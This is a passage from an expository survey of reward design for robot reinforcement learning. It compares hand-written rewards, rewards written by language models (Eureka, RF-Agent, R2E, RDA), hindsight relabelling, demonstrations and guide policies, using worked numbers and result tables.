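The practical view works best when testers can see everything that matters. Someone can notice most of a walking robot's faults by watching it for an hour. But to be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once in a million trips, a tester would need about three million trips without a crash. Good behaviour in testing may also not last if more training or a better algorithm uncovers a loophole like the flipped brick. Checking what the reward implies is therefore useful for serious but rare failures, even if the trained policy looks good.

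*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes a position between the two. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, based on the situations the designer had in mind. When the robot meets something new, such as unfamiliar terrain, it considers the different goals that could have led someone to write that reward, and plans cautiously. The Hungry Thirsty results support the paper's premise, since many participants wrote rewards that were right for one layout but wrong for another.

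Designers can also check a reward directly against people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. It warns that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

### Requiring hints to improve the task

If the designer writes the task reward and the hints separately, the learning program still has to combine them. The usual way is to add them with a fixed weight, which someone has to tune. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, let the program adjust the weight during training. They call the hand-written reward with its hints the heuristic reward, and their method HEPO. It looks for a policy π that solves:

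maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the return from the task reward, and H is the return from the heuristic reward. A second policy, π_H, learns from the heuristic reward alone. The constraint requires the main policy to do the task at least as well as π_H.

The program repeats four steps:

1. Each policy carries out half of the practice trials.
2. The hints-only policy learns from all the trials, using the heuristic reward h.
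3. The main policy learns from the same trials, using the reward (1 + α)·r + h, where r is the task reward and α is a number that is never negative.
4. The program estimates which policy does the task better. If the main policy is behind, α goes up, and if it is ahead, α goes down.

Suppose a step earns 1 point of task reward and 2 points of heuristic reward. When α is 0, task reward makes up a third of the total. If the main policy falls behind and α rises to 4, task reward makes up 5 of the 7 points. Because the policies share their experience, the method needs no more practice than ordinary PPO, but the program has to correct for half of the trials coming from the other policy.

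Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, including walking, flying a helicopter and handling objects with two robot hands. The task reward was the distance or speed achieved, or 1 for reaching a goal. They scaled the results so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's own heuristic reward, and averaged the middle half of all runs:

| Training reward | Average score |
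|---|---|
| Task and heuristic rewards, combined by HEPO | 1.13 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards with a fixed weight | 0.84 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward plus changes in the heuristic reward, as with a potential | 0.02 |

HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic reward alone on a given task, a modest but statistically significant advantage. The task reward alone scored low, which shows how much these robots depended on the heuristic reward.

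The last row is weaker evidence against potential-based hints than it looks, because the test was harsh. Lee, Hong and Agrawal used each heuristic reward as the potential, but its designers had written it as a reward to collect at every step, and it may be a poor estimate of how promising a state is. Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, built potentials from a few chosen features and got good results on a running humanoid.

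In a second experiment, twelve graduate students quickly wrote rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet, half of them testing their ideas with HEPO and half with PPO. Lee, Hong and Agrawal then trained both methods on all twelve rewards. HEPO did significantly better on nine, with an average score of 0.94 against 0.44 for PPO. On one student's reward, which set the penalty on the arm's actions to 1 instead of the original 7.5, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO 1.68. Five of the students' rewards also beat the benchmark's carefully engineered one with ordinary PPO, scoring about 1.5 or more, so the extra engineering had not produced an especially good reward.

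On three of the twelve rewards, both methods scored zero. In two of these, the student got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The constraint doesn't help here, because if the hints-only policy never opens the cabinet, a main policy that never opens it does the task equally well, so α does not rise. Similarly, HEPO did much worse when the main policy only had to match a policy trained on the task reward alone, which often learned very little.

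HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task. Once the main policy is ahead, α falls towards zero, but the hints keep their full weight and can still pull the robot away from the best behaviour. The 2025 version of *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* adds that training two policies takes more memory, which could be a problem for very large models. The method also takes the task reward as given, so for a self-driving car, someone would still have to decide how many successful trips are worth one crash.

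## Rewards written by language models, measured against experts' rewards

HEPO limits the harm from badly weighted hints, but someone still has to write the hints. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, AI systems that write text and code, to do this. A reward function is a short program, so a model can write dozens in a few minutes, and researchers can test each one by training a robot with it in a simulator.

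Lee and colleagues trace the approach to Eureka, a program that Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes what the robot senses.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. A standard learning program trains a separate policy on each candidate.
4. The simulator scores each policy on the task metric, such as success rate or forward speed.
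5. The model receives the best candidate, its score and a record of how each reward term changed during training. It then writes the next 16 candidates.

The record of each reward term during training shows what to fix. If a term hardly changes, the robot is not learning to increase it. If one term is far larger than the rest, the others may have little effect on what the robot learns.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

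### Better ways to search

Eureka passes on only the best candidate from the latest round. If a whole round is worse than the one before, the better reward is lost. Two newer programs also keep information from earlier rounds.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward function in a tree, where each branch leads from a reward to its revisions. To decide which one to revise next, the program follows the branch with the highest priority:

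priority = scaled score + λ·[ √( 2·log(N + 1) ÷ n ) + v ]

The scaled score runs from 0 for the worst reward to 1 for the best. N is how often the search has visited the parent, n is how often it has visited this revision, and v reflects the language model's estimate of how well the reward will work. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks towards zero. If the search has visited the parent nine times, a revision with one visit gets a bonus of 0.86 and one with eight visits gets 0.30. Early on, the search can therefore pick a rarely visited reward over one that scored much better.

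*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three different sets of instructions. As an "Explorer" it looks for new kinds of term, as a "Guardian" it adjusts the best reward cautiously, and as an "Evolver" it combines two good rewards. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth. On one task, the Explorer's rewards did much worse than the Guardian's, with an average score of 4.9 against 18.8.

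Chang and colleagues print the rewards from one search, for a task in which two simulated hands lift a pot by its handles to a target position. The first reward was:

exp(−distance from hands to handles) + 2·exp(−d ÷ 0.1) + 0.5·exp(−speed ÷ 0.5)

Here d is the distance from the pot to its target, and the last term rewards a steady pot. Policies trained on this reward never succeeded, probably because the robot, like the walking robots, gets more reward for doing nothing than for a first attempt. If distances are in metres and the pot is half a metre from the target, bringing it 10 centimetres closer raises the second term by only 0.02, while moving it at half a metre per second lowers the third term by 0.32.

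The Explorer's version rewarded steadiness only within 20 centimetres of the target, extended the range of the distance term, and added a bonus for upward speed while the pot was still low. The Guardian then capped the bonus and extended the distance term's range again, and performance rose sharply. The upward bonus has the same flaw as the reward that kept the bicycle circling, because it doesn't penalize moving down. A robot could in principle collect it by bobbing the pot up and down.

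### What an expert's reward adds

Both studies used tasks from IsaacGym, a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. "Human" in such studies nearly always means the reward that came with the benchmark, written by the researchers who designed the task. Both studies also trained policies on a "sparse" reward, so their results show how much the experts' terms are worth:

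| Task | Task metric | Sparse, Gao and colleagues | Expert, Gao and colleagues | Sparse, Chang and colleagues | Expert, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged) | Forward speed | 0.14 | 6.75 | 1.00 | 6.33 |
| Humanoid | Forward speed | 3.01 | 5.89 | – | – |
| Anymal | Minus the error in following commands | −2.05 | −0.03 | −1.96 | −0.02 |
| Quadcopter | Minus the distance to a target | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
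| Allegro hand | Successes in a row at turning an object | 0.03 | 11.41 | 0.06 | 11.37 |
| Shadow hand | The same | 0.04 | 8.56 | 0.05 | 6.94 |
| Franka arm | Share of attempts that open a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The gap is largest for the two robot hands, where the learner gets no reward until it has turned the object to the right angle. These robots probably never received any reward. The expert's reward helps much less on the cabinet, because robots trained with it rarely open the cabinet either.

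The "sparse" reward that Gao and colleagues use is the task metric itself, though, and it can be dense. For the Ant, it rewards forward movement at every step, yet the robot hardly learned to run. For Anymal and the quadcopter, the metric is also informative at every step, but it is never positive, so a robot can score better by crashing early, as with the walking robots.

Chang and colleagues describe their sparse reward as one given only when the robot completes the task. This is clear for the cabinet task, but the Ant's task is to run as fast as possible, which has no point of completion, so it is unclear what the Ant was rewarded for. The quadcopter's sparse score is a quarter as far from zero as in the other study, so the two studies' baselines are not interchangeable.

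### The machine-written rewards on the same tasks

Each program tried 80 reward functions per task. Both studies summarise the results with a normalised score:

(method − sparse) ÷ (expert − sparse)

A score of 0 means no better than the sparse reward, and 1 means as good as the expert's. Working it out separately for each task, from the published averages, gives a different impression from the overall average:

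| Task | Eureka, Gao and colleagues | RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues | Eureka, Chang and colleagues | R2E, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid | 0.84 | 1.17 | – | – |
| Anymal | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Allegro hand | 1.98 | 2.11 | 1.70 | 2.07 |
| Shadow hand | 1.44 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Franka arm | 6.9 | 10.7 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
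| Average | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| Average without the Franka arm | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.36 |

The cabinet task accounts for more than half of RF-Agent's average. The arm did improve at this task, from opening the cabinet 11% of the time to 79%. But the formula divides by the expert's lead over the sparse reward, which is only 0.07 here, so one weak expert reward inflates the average. Some students in the HEPO study also beat a benchmark's cabinet reward.

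Without that task, the machine-written rewards are about a third better than the experts', and most of the difference comes from the two robot hands. The two kinds of reward perform about equally well on walking and flying. The scores also depend on the choice of sparse baseline. R2E's quadcopter scores 1.27, but the same flight would score about 1.06 with the other study's sparse result as the zero point.

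The studies also disagree about Eureka. Its reward for the Shadow hand scored 12.27 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and clearly beat the expert's. Chang and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and Eureka's reward scored 4.93, below the expert's. RF-Agent's score on that task also fell, from 14.09 to 7.97. Each team found that its own program did best, as usually happens when a team sets up its rivals' programs itself.

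Results on two-handed tasks, which are harder, show that a good expert reward is still hard to beat with a simple search and a small model. For these tasks, Gao and colleagues raised the limit to 512 candidates per task and used only GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. On three tasks where the expert's reward already worked well, including stacking blocks and opening a bottle, Eureka reached less than half the expert's success rate, while RF-Agent matched the expert or did slightly better. Where the expert's reward worked poorly, all the language-model methods did well.

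### How much of the lead comes from the search

The experts' side of the comparison is one fixed formula. The other side is the best of 80. Chang and colleagues varied the size of the search, which gives some idea of what the extra attempts are worth:

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Total | Ant | Allegro hand | Opening a pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 60% |
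| 5 | 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 75% |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 65% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 90% |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 95% |
| Expert's reward | – | 1 | 6.33 | 11.37 | – |

On the Ant, the best of the first 16 candidates was clearly worse than the expert's reward, and so was the best of 48 over three rounds. The candidates beat the expert's reward only after more rounds. On the Allegro hand, the first round already beat the expert, so the size of the search can't fully explain the lead there. Revising candidates also helped more than generating more of them, since 40 candidates over five rounds did better than 48 over three on every task.

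Nobody knows how many training runs the benchmark's designers used to tune their own rewards. Most experts tune by trial and error, so they surely ran more than one, but perhaps with a different learning algorithm or for a goal that the metric doesn't measure. For example, the Ant's metric counts only speed, so an expert who also penalises wasted effort gives up some speed for a benefit that the metric doesn't count.

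Neither study lets a program adjust the weights of the expert's reward over the same 80 runs, which would be a fairer test. Both retrain with the chosen reward several times before reporting a score. This guards against one lucky run but not against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, because the search picks the reward that suits one particular version of PPO.

The search costs little compared with an expert's time. Writing all the Ant rewards with RF-Agent cost 32 cents in language model fees. Training accounts for nearly all the expense. R2E took 48 minutes for the Ant and 12 hours for the Allegro hand on four graphics cards, and RF-Agent took about 40 hours for each two-handed task. By comparison, Hwangbo and colleagues allowed two days of a person's work to tune a walking reward. These searches all ran in simulation, and 80 training runs would be much less practical on a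 physical arm.

### Watching the robot as well as the score

A search based only on numerical scores will accept any behaviour that scores well. Lee and colleagues found a clear example with a simulated humanoid that had to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the robot got the package to the target by throwing it.

Their program, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks, looks at images of the trained robot and scores each subtask as failed, partly done or done. It then describes what went wrong and revises the reward to fix it.

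In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest on the package and pushed. According to the report, its hands were barely touching the package. The old reward function had rewarded forward movement whether or not the hands were in place, so the program multiplied that term by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right 0.1, the robot now gets a tenth of the reward for moving forward, whereas averaging the scores would have given it half.

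The robot delivered the package every time by the second round, but a separate model rated how well it followed the instruction at 0.30 out of 1. That rating rose to 0.68 with further revisions, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy and 0.08 for the policy trained with the expert reward.

Lee and colleagues ran the same comparison on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Here "sparse" really does mean 1 for success and 0 otherwise:

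| Reward | Success rate | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Expert | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

This is the clearest measure of how much expert rewards help on such tasks. Expert rewards raised the success rate by 57 percentage points, and the machine-written rewards raised it by another 13 to 16. RDA was also the only method that succeeded at the hardest task, plugging in a charger.

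On four whole-body tasks for the humanoid, policies trained on the expert rewards succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 42% for RDA. Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA but followed the instructions less well, scoring 0.47 to RDA's 0.70. The comparison is partly unfair to the experts because the benchmark had no written instructions for these tasks. Lee and colleagues wrote them, so the original designers could not have designed their rewards to match. Lee and colleagues also trained the policies for every reward with their own learning program and a fixed amount of practice.

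Two further tests show where RDA's advantage comes from. On the charger and package tasks, adding the visual reports to Eureka raised its average success from 0.55 to 0.83 and its rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Both versions continued training from the previous round's best policy. The number of candidates per round mattered as much. RDA succeeded 20% of the time with one candidate and every time with eight. A full search took 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

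Even with RDA, the reward for catching the ball in a basketball task discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. Popov's arm had a similar problem earlier, when it held on to its brick.

### When a language model's reward fails

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at what goes wrong when a model writes a reward with little or no searching. Most of their tasks take place in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the program has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They compared five conditions, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write the rewards. The "revised" rewards went through up to three rounds of short training and correction. The table gives success rates for six of the 13 tasks:

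| Task | No hints | Model's first attempt | Revised | Hand-written | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 67.5% |

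Hand-written hints improved results by almost 98 percentage points on DoorKey but worsened them on FourRooms. Hints written by language models followed the same pattern. Both kinds helped most on tasks with a clear order of steps, such as fetching a key before opening a door.

A curiosity reward needs no knowledge of the task. It did badly here, partly because of its weight. On a smaller DoorKey grid, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the success rate from about 15% to 100%. On the 8×8 grid, no tested weight raised the success rate above 1%.

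The failed rewards had two common faults. Some rewarded routine actions too heavily. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the program walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Others contained errors about the simulator, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt documented every action and variable. Occasionally, the hints were too small to have an effect.

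When Wang and colleagues trained five model-written rewards five times each on the larger DoorKey grid, an estimated 96% of the variation in results came from the choice of reward rather than from chance differences between training runs. This is why generating several candidates helps so much. Choosing the best of three first attempts reached 92.3%, close to the 97.6% reached by revising one.

During revision, a program checks each short training run for warning signs, such as a high reward with a success rate below 20%, and passes any warning to the language model. This check failed on two running tasks that had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The program therefore warned of reward hacking every time, and the model kept removing terms that had been working. On one of these tasks, Hopper, training with the revised rewards reached a score of 525, compared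 with 882 for the ordinary reward over the same total training time.

### Preferences turned into a potential

None of these searches restricts the language model to shaping rewards that cancel out, so they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* provides that guarantee by using a vision-language model to judge which of two situations is better and turning these preferences into a potential function.

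The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is to assume that the chance of preferring situation A to situation B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Φ(B) − Φ(A)))

If the model picks A over B three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. A program adjusts the scores until they fit many such comparisons, and can then estimate the score of a situation that the model has never compared.

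Using the scores as a potential makes the model's mistakes less harmful, because the robot cannot keep collecting reward for a situation that only looks like success. The robot may still waste practice time because of them.

Lee and colleagues argue that preferences are often too sparse for fine control, and that large reward models take a lot of compute to run alongside thousands of simulated robots. A reward written as code takes very little compute, and a person can read it.

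### Has the expertise been replaced or moved?

The best evidence that language models can replace an expert comes from tasks that are unlikely to have a published reward. Gao and colleagues invented two such tasks for the Ant: lying on its back with its feet in the air, and running to a checkpoint and back. With GPT-4o-mini writing the rewards, RF-Agent succeeded 73% of the time on the first task and 82% on the second, compared with 12% and 5% for a reward given only for success. The study had no expert reward for comparison, although an expert could write one.

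Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's machine-written rewards with the experts' on the same behaviour, and found that most were only weakly correlated, especially on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated and still trained better policies than the experts' rewards did.

Even so, much of what an expert knows enters the process at other points, including through the text the language model was trained on. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o and changed nothing else, Eureka's average without the cabinet task rose from about 0.83 to 1.19, evidently because the larger model contributed more useful knowledge or better reasoning. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether their models were trained on MiniGrid's code.

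Some of the human knowledge is in the simulator code that the model receives. For the Ant, this code calculates a potential, equal to minus the distance to a target divided by the length of a time step, and stores the previous value. The model only has to subtract the previous potential from the current one to get a reward for progress. In the pot-lifting task, the positions of both handles are provided as variables, so somebody had already decided that the handles matter.

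However, giving the model more information can lower the success rate. In a small test on KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues removed the simulator's written descriptions of events, and the success rate rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. The descriptions seem to have led the model to write rewards that were too specific.

The prompts also contain a lot of advice, much like what an experienced designer would tell a student. Chang and colleagues tell the model to keep each term roughly between −5 and 5, avoid sudden jumps and tie every term to a clear behaviour. Lee and colleagues ask for a large bonus at the end.

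Wang and colleagues measured how much such advice helps. On KeyCorridor, the full revision process succeeded 86.7% of the time. When the model received only the scores and a request to improve the reward, the success rate fell to 11.5%. Adding back a fixed list of common mistakes, written by people, raised it to 70.7% without any diagnosis of the particular reward.

Stronger models may need less of this help. With the list and full documentation in the prompt from the start, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 84.2% of the time on its first attempt and 99.9% after revision, while Haiku's success rate fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. But with only ten runs per condition, the difference between first attempts and revisions was not statistically reliable for any of the six combinations of model and task.

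The task metric is the hardest part to delegate to a language model, because the search uses it to define success. Eureka's thrown package counted as a success under the metric. RDA caught this kind of mistake only because someone had written an instruction to stay in contact.

Language models have taken over the work of combining and weighting the terms more completely than any other part of reward design. One of Ma and colleagues' tests supports this division of labour. They started Eureka from the expert's reward instead of from nothing, and it produced better rewards than either the expert or the ordinary version of Eureka, even when the expert's reward was poor. Their explanation is that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward out of them.

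## Learning from success alone: demonstrations, relabelled goals and pretrained policies

Rewards for partial progress, whether written by a person or a language model, help a robot reach its first success. A robot that can reach it another way may not need them. Smart and Kaelbling's corridor robot succeeded without them in 2002 because a person or a simple controller drove it first. Since 2017, researchers have extended this approach to robot arms and hands that handle objects, and have also found a way for robots to learn from failed trials.

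### Learning from a miss

A hockey shot that goes wide of the net would have scored if the net had stood further over. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, use this example to explain their method, which they tested on a simulated arm that moves a box or a puck to a target position. Their learning program, DDPG, was of the same kind as Popov's. One neural network estimates Q-values, and a second, the policy, learns to choose actions with high Q-values. The method works like this:

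1. The program picks a goal position for the box, and both networks receive the goal as an input along with the state.
2. The arm acts for a whole trial. Each step earns 0 if the box is at the goal and −1 otherwise.
3. The program stores every step in its memory with the original goal.
4. It stores each step again with a different goal, chosen from the positions that the box actually reached, and recalculates the reward for that goal.
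5. It updates both networks from a random sample of stored steps.

Suppose the goal is 20 centimetres to the left and the box ends up 10 centimetres to the right. Every step earned −1, so the trial contains no useful feedback. If the goal is changed to the box's final position, the last steps earn 0, and the program can learn how to move a box 10 centimetres to the right. Because the goal is an input to the networks, learning about one position also helps with others nearby. The relabelled steps are valid experience because the goal doesn't affect how the box responds to the arm's actions, and Q-learning can use actions chosen for a different goal.

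The effect is clearest in a puzzle with a row of switches, where the program has to match a target pattern by flipping one switch at a time. The program could solve rows of up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns, without relabelling, but with it the program easily solved rows of 50, which have about a million billion.

The arm had to push a box across a table, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. DDPG alone learned none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding only. With relabelling, it learned all three almost perfectly. The best version stored each step with the original goal and again with four or eight positions reached later in the same trial as substitute goals.

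Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place policy on a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five attempts. They had trained it on exact positions, so it was not robust to small errors from the camera. After they added random errors of about a centimetre to the positions and retrained the policy, it succeeded in five of five.

### Why distance rewards did worse

The same study replaced the success reward with hand-written ones based on the distance from the box to the goal:

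reward = λ·(old distance)ᵖ − (new distance)ᵖ

The arm loses points at every step for the remaining distance when λ is 0, and earns points for reducing that distance when λ is 1. It learned none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. An extra reward for moving the gripper towards the box did not help either.

One reason the researchers give is that the distance over a whole trial is not the same as whether the box ends up near the goal. Another is that these rewards penalise clumsy pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. Suppose the box is 20 centimetres from the goal and the penalty is the squared distance, which worked best of the versions they tried. If the arm leaves the box alone, the penalty is 400 per step. If it pushes the box 5 centimetres in a random direction, the penalty averages 425. With the success reward, a bad push doesn't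 lower the reward, because the arm would receive −1 anyway.

The experiment is stronger evidence against simple distance rewards than against hand-written rewards in general. In the same year, an arm had learned to stack bricks with Popov's staged reward, and Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that successful rewards for such tasks are usually more complicated than theirs. They add that designing one takes a lot of knowledge of the task and may not be much easier than programming the movement directly.

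### Which tasks allow relabelling

Relabelling requires the program to identify, from any situation, a goal that the situation achieves. This is easy when the task is to move a box to a chosen position, because wherever the box is, that position can be treated as the goal. Relabelling is harder when the aim is to avoid something, such as falling over while walking, because a robot that falls has not achieved some other goal that anyone would want.

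Relabelling also works only if the robot accidentally changes something relevant to the goal. If the arm never touches the box, the only new goal available is the box's starting position, which the arm can achieve by doing nothing. This made picking up a box difficult to learn. Random movement almost never grasps the box, so the relabelled goals are on the table and don't teach the arm to lift.

Andrychowicz and colleagues solved this problem by recording one state in which the gripper already held the box and starting half of the trials from it. They later found that this was unnecessary if some goals were on the table and some in the air. Perhaps the arm first learned to push the box, which kept the gripper close enough to grasp it occasionally.

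### Demonstrations instead of a tuned reward

Inserting a plug into a socket is hard to learn from a distance reward because the plug has to go in through the opening. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) found that an arm rewarded for getting closer to the bottom of the socket soon pressed the plug against the outside and never explored around the opening.

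They compared two remedies on four simulated tasks: inserting a peg, a computer drive, a springy clip and a cable. The first was a hand-written reward with two stages, one for lining up the plug with the opening and one for pushing it in. The designers had to weight each direction of movement carefully and balance the two stages. The second was a reward of 10 for success and 0 otherwise, combined with 100 demonstrations. A person gave these by guiding an arm by hand, which took 10 to 15 minutes per task.

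The program put the demonstrations in its memory before training and never deleted them. It learned from them the same way as from its own trials. It also updated the networks 40 times per step and replayed the most informative steps more often, which helped the single reward at the end of each demonstration spread back to earlier actions.

With demonstrations, the success reward worked almost as well as the two-stage reward. It also worked better than the two-stage reward without demonstrations, which was enough for the arm to learn every task. The trained arm usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. A policy that only copied the demonstrations did poorly on every task, so most of the skill came from practice.

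One demonstration was enough for the clip task, and demonstrations beyond about 50 added little benefit. On a real arm, the program with demonstrations and a success reward learned to insert the clip faster than the one with the two-stage reward, though Vecerik and colleagues plotted only two runs.

### Stacking blocks from demonstrations

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, combined relabelling with 100 demonstrations per task, recorded by a person in virtual reality. On the tasks from the relabelling study, the arm learned pushing about four times as fast with the demonstrations and sliding about twice as fast. It also learned a longer task that relabelling alone could not teach it, which was to pick up a box without starting from a recorded grasp. Learning to pick up the box took about a million steps, or roughly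 six hours of practice.

Their program also trained the policy to copy the demonstrator directly, using this penalty on the difference between the policy's action and the demonstrated one:

penalty = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², counting only steps where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

Here a is the action the demonstrator took in state s. The condition turns off copying wherever the program estimates that its own action is better, so bad demonstrations do less harm. In the sliding task, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

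The researchers then had the arm build towers of up to six blocks, with the first block already in place. For the shorter towers, the reward was 1 when every block was in place and 0 otherwise. For taller ones they used a "step" reward, which goes up by 1 for each block in place. In the versions with restarts, the simulator began some trials partway through a demonstration. The table gives success rates:

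| Tower and reward | With demonstrations | With demonstrations and restarts | Copying only | Relabelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, success only | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, success only | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, success only | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Demonstrations alone were no longer enough for four blocks. Adding a reward for each block, a simple hand-written hint, raised the success rate from 1% to 91%, a larger gain than restarts gave. The results for the tallest towers are rough because Nair and colleagues had the computing power for only two runs with four or five blocks and one with six.

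The step reward also brought back the problem seen with Popov's arm, which held on to its brick. When the program had the demonstrations in memory but no penalty for departing from them, it learned to place one more block and then stop, because trying to add another could knock over the tower and lose the reward it was already receiving. The penalty pushed the arm to copy the demonstrations and continue stacking.

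### A hand with 24 joints

Demonstrations can also show a robot how people would like it to move. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used 25 demonstrations per task to train a simulated five-fingered hand to carry a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door and turn a pen to a given angle.

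Their program first trained the policy to copy the demonstrations. Policies trained only this way usually failed. The hammering policy, for example, could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The program then improved the policy by policy gradient with a success reward, while still pushing it towards the demonstrated actions. The factor scaling this push shrank by 5% with each update, to about 8% of its original size after 50 updates.

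The table shows how many hours of simulated practice the hand needed to reach a 90% success rate:

| Task | Success reward and demonstrations | Hand-written dense reward | Success reward only | Speed-up over the dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never learned | 17 times |
| Hammering | 6.1 | 50 | Never learned | 8 times |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | Never learned | 3.5 times |
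| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 | 29 times |

The pen task shows the largest speed-up, but Rajeswaran and colleagues took its demonstrations from a trained policy rather than from people, because turning a pen in virtual reality is difficult without a sense of touch. That policy had trained for a long time on a carefully shaped, hand-written reward. The hand then learned quickly without that reward, but still depended on it indirectly through the demonstrations. The hours in the table do not include training the demonstrator.

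On the other tasks, policies trained on the dense rewards gripped objects in odd ways and coped badly when the ball's size or weight changed. Policies trained with human demonstrations moved more naturally and handled the changes better.

### Why copying a policy can fail

Nair and colleagues trained an arm to copy demonstrations and then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning, but the arm did no better than with copying alone. The policy had learned from the demonstrations, but the network that estimates Q-values had not, so its early estimates were wrong. Training the policy on those estimates made it lose its skill almost at once. *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) shows the same collapse in a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, whose performance fell as soon as reinforcement learning began and did not recover.

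The method in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by keeping the existing policy separate from the one being trained. The existing policy, called the guide, controls the robot for the first h steps of a trial, and the new policy controls the rest. At first, h is the length of the whole trial. As the new policy improves, the program gradually reduces h until the new policy does the whole task.

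A guide can greatly reduce the number of attempts a robot needs. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row from four options each, so that a robot choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a guide reliably makes the first nine choices, the robot needs four attempts on average to find the tenth. The guide then makes only the first eight, and the robot, which already knows the last choice, needs about four more attempts to find the ninth. Repeating this for all ten choices takes about 40 attempts. Doubling the length of the task only doubles the number of attempts, as it would with immediate feedback on every choice, but nobody has to write a reward for each step.

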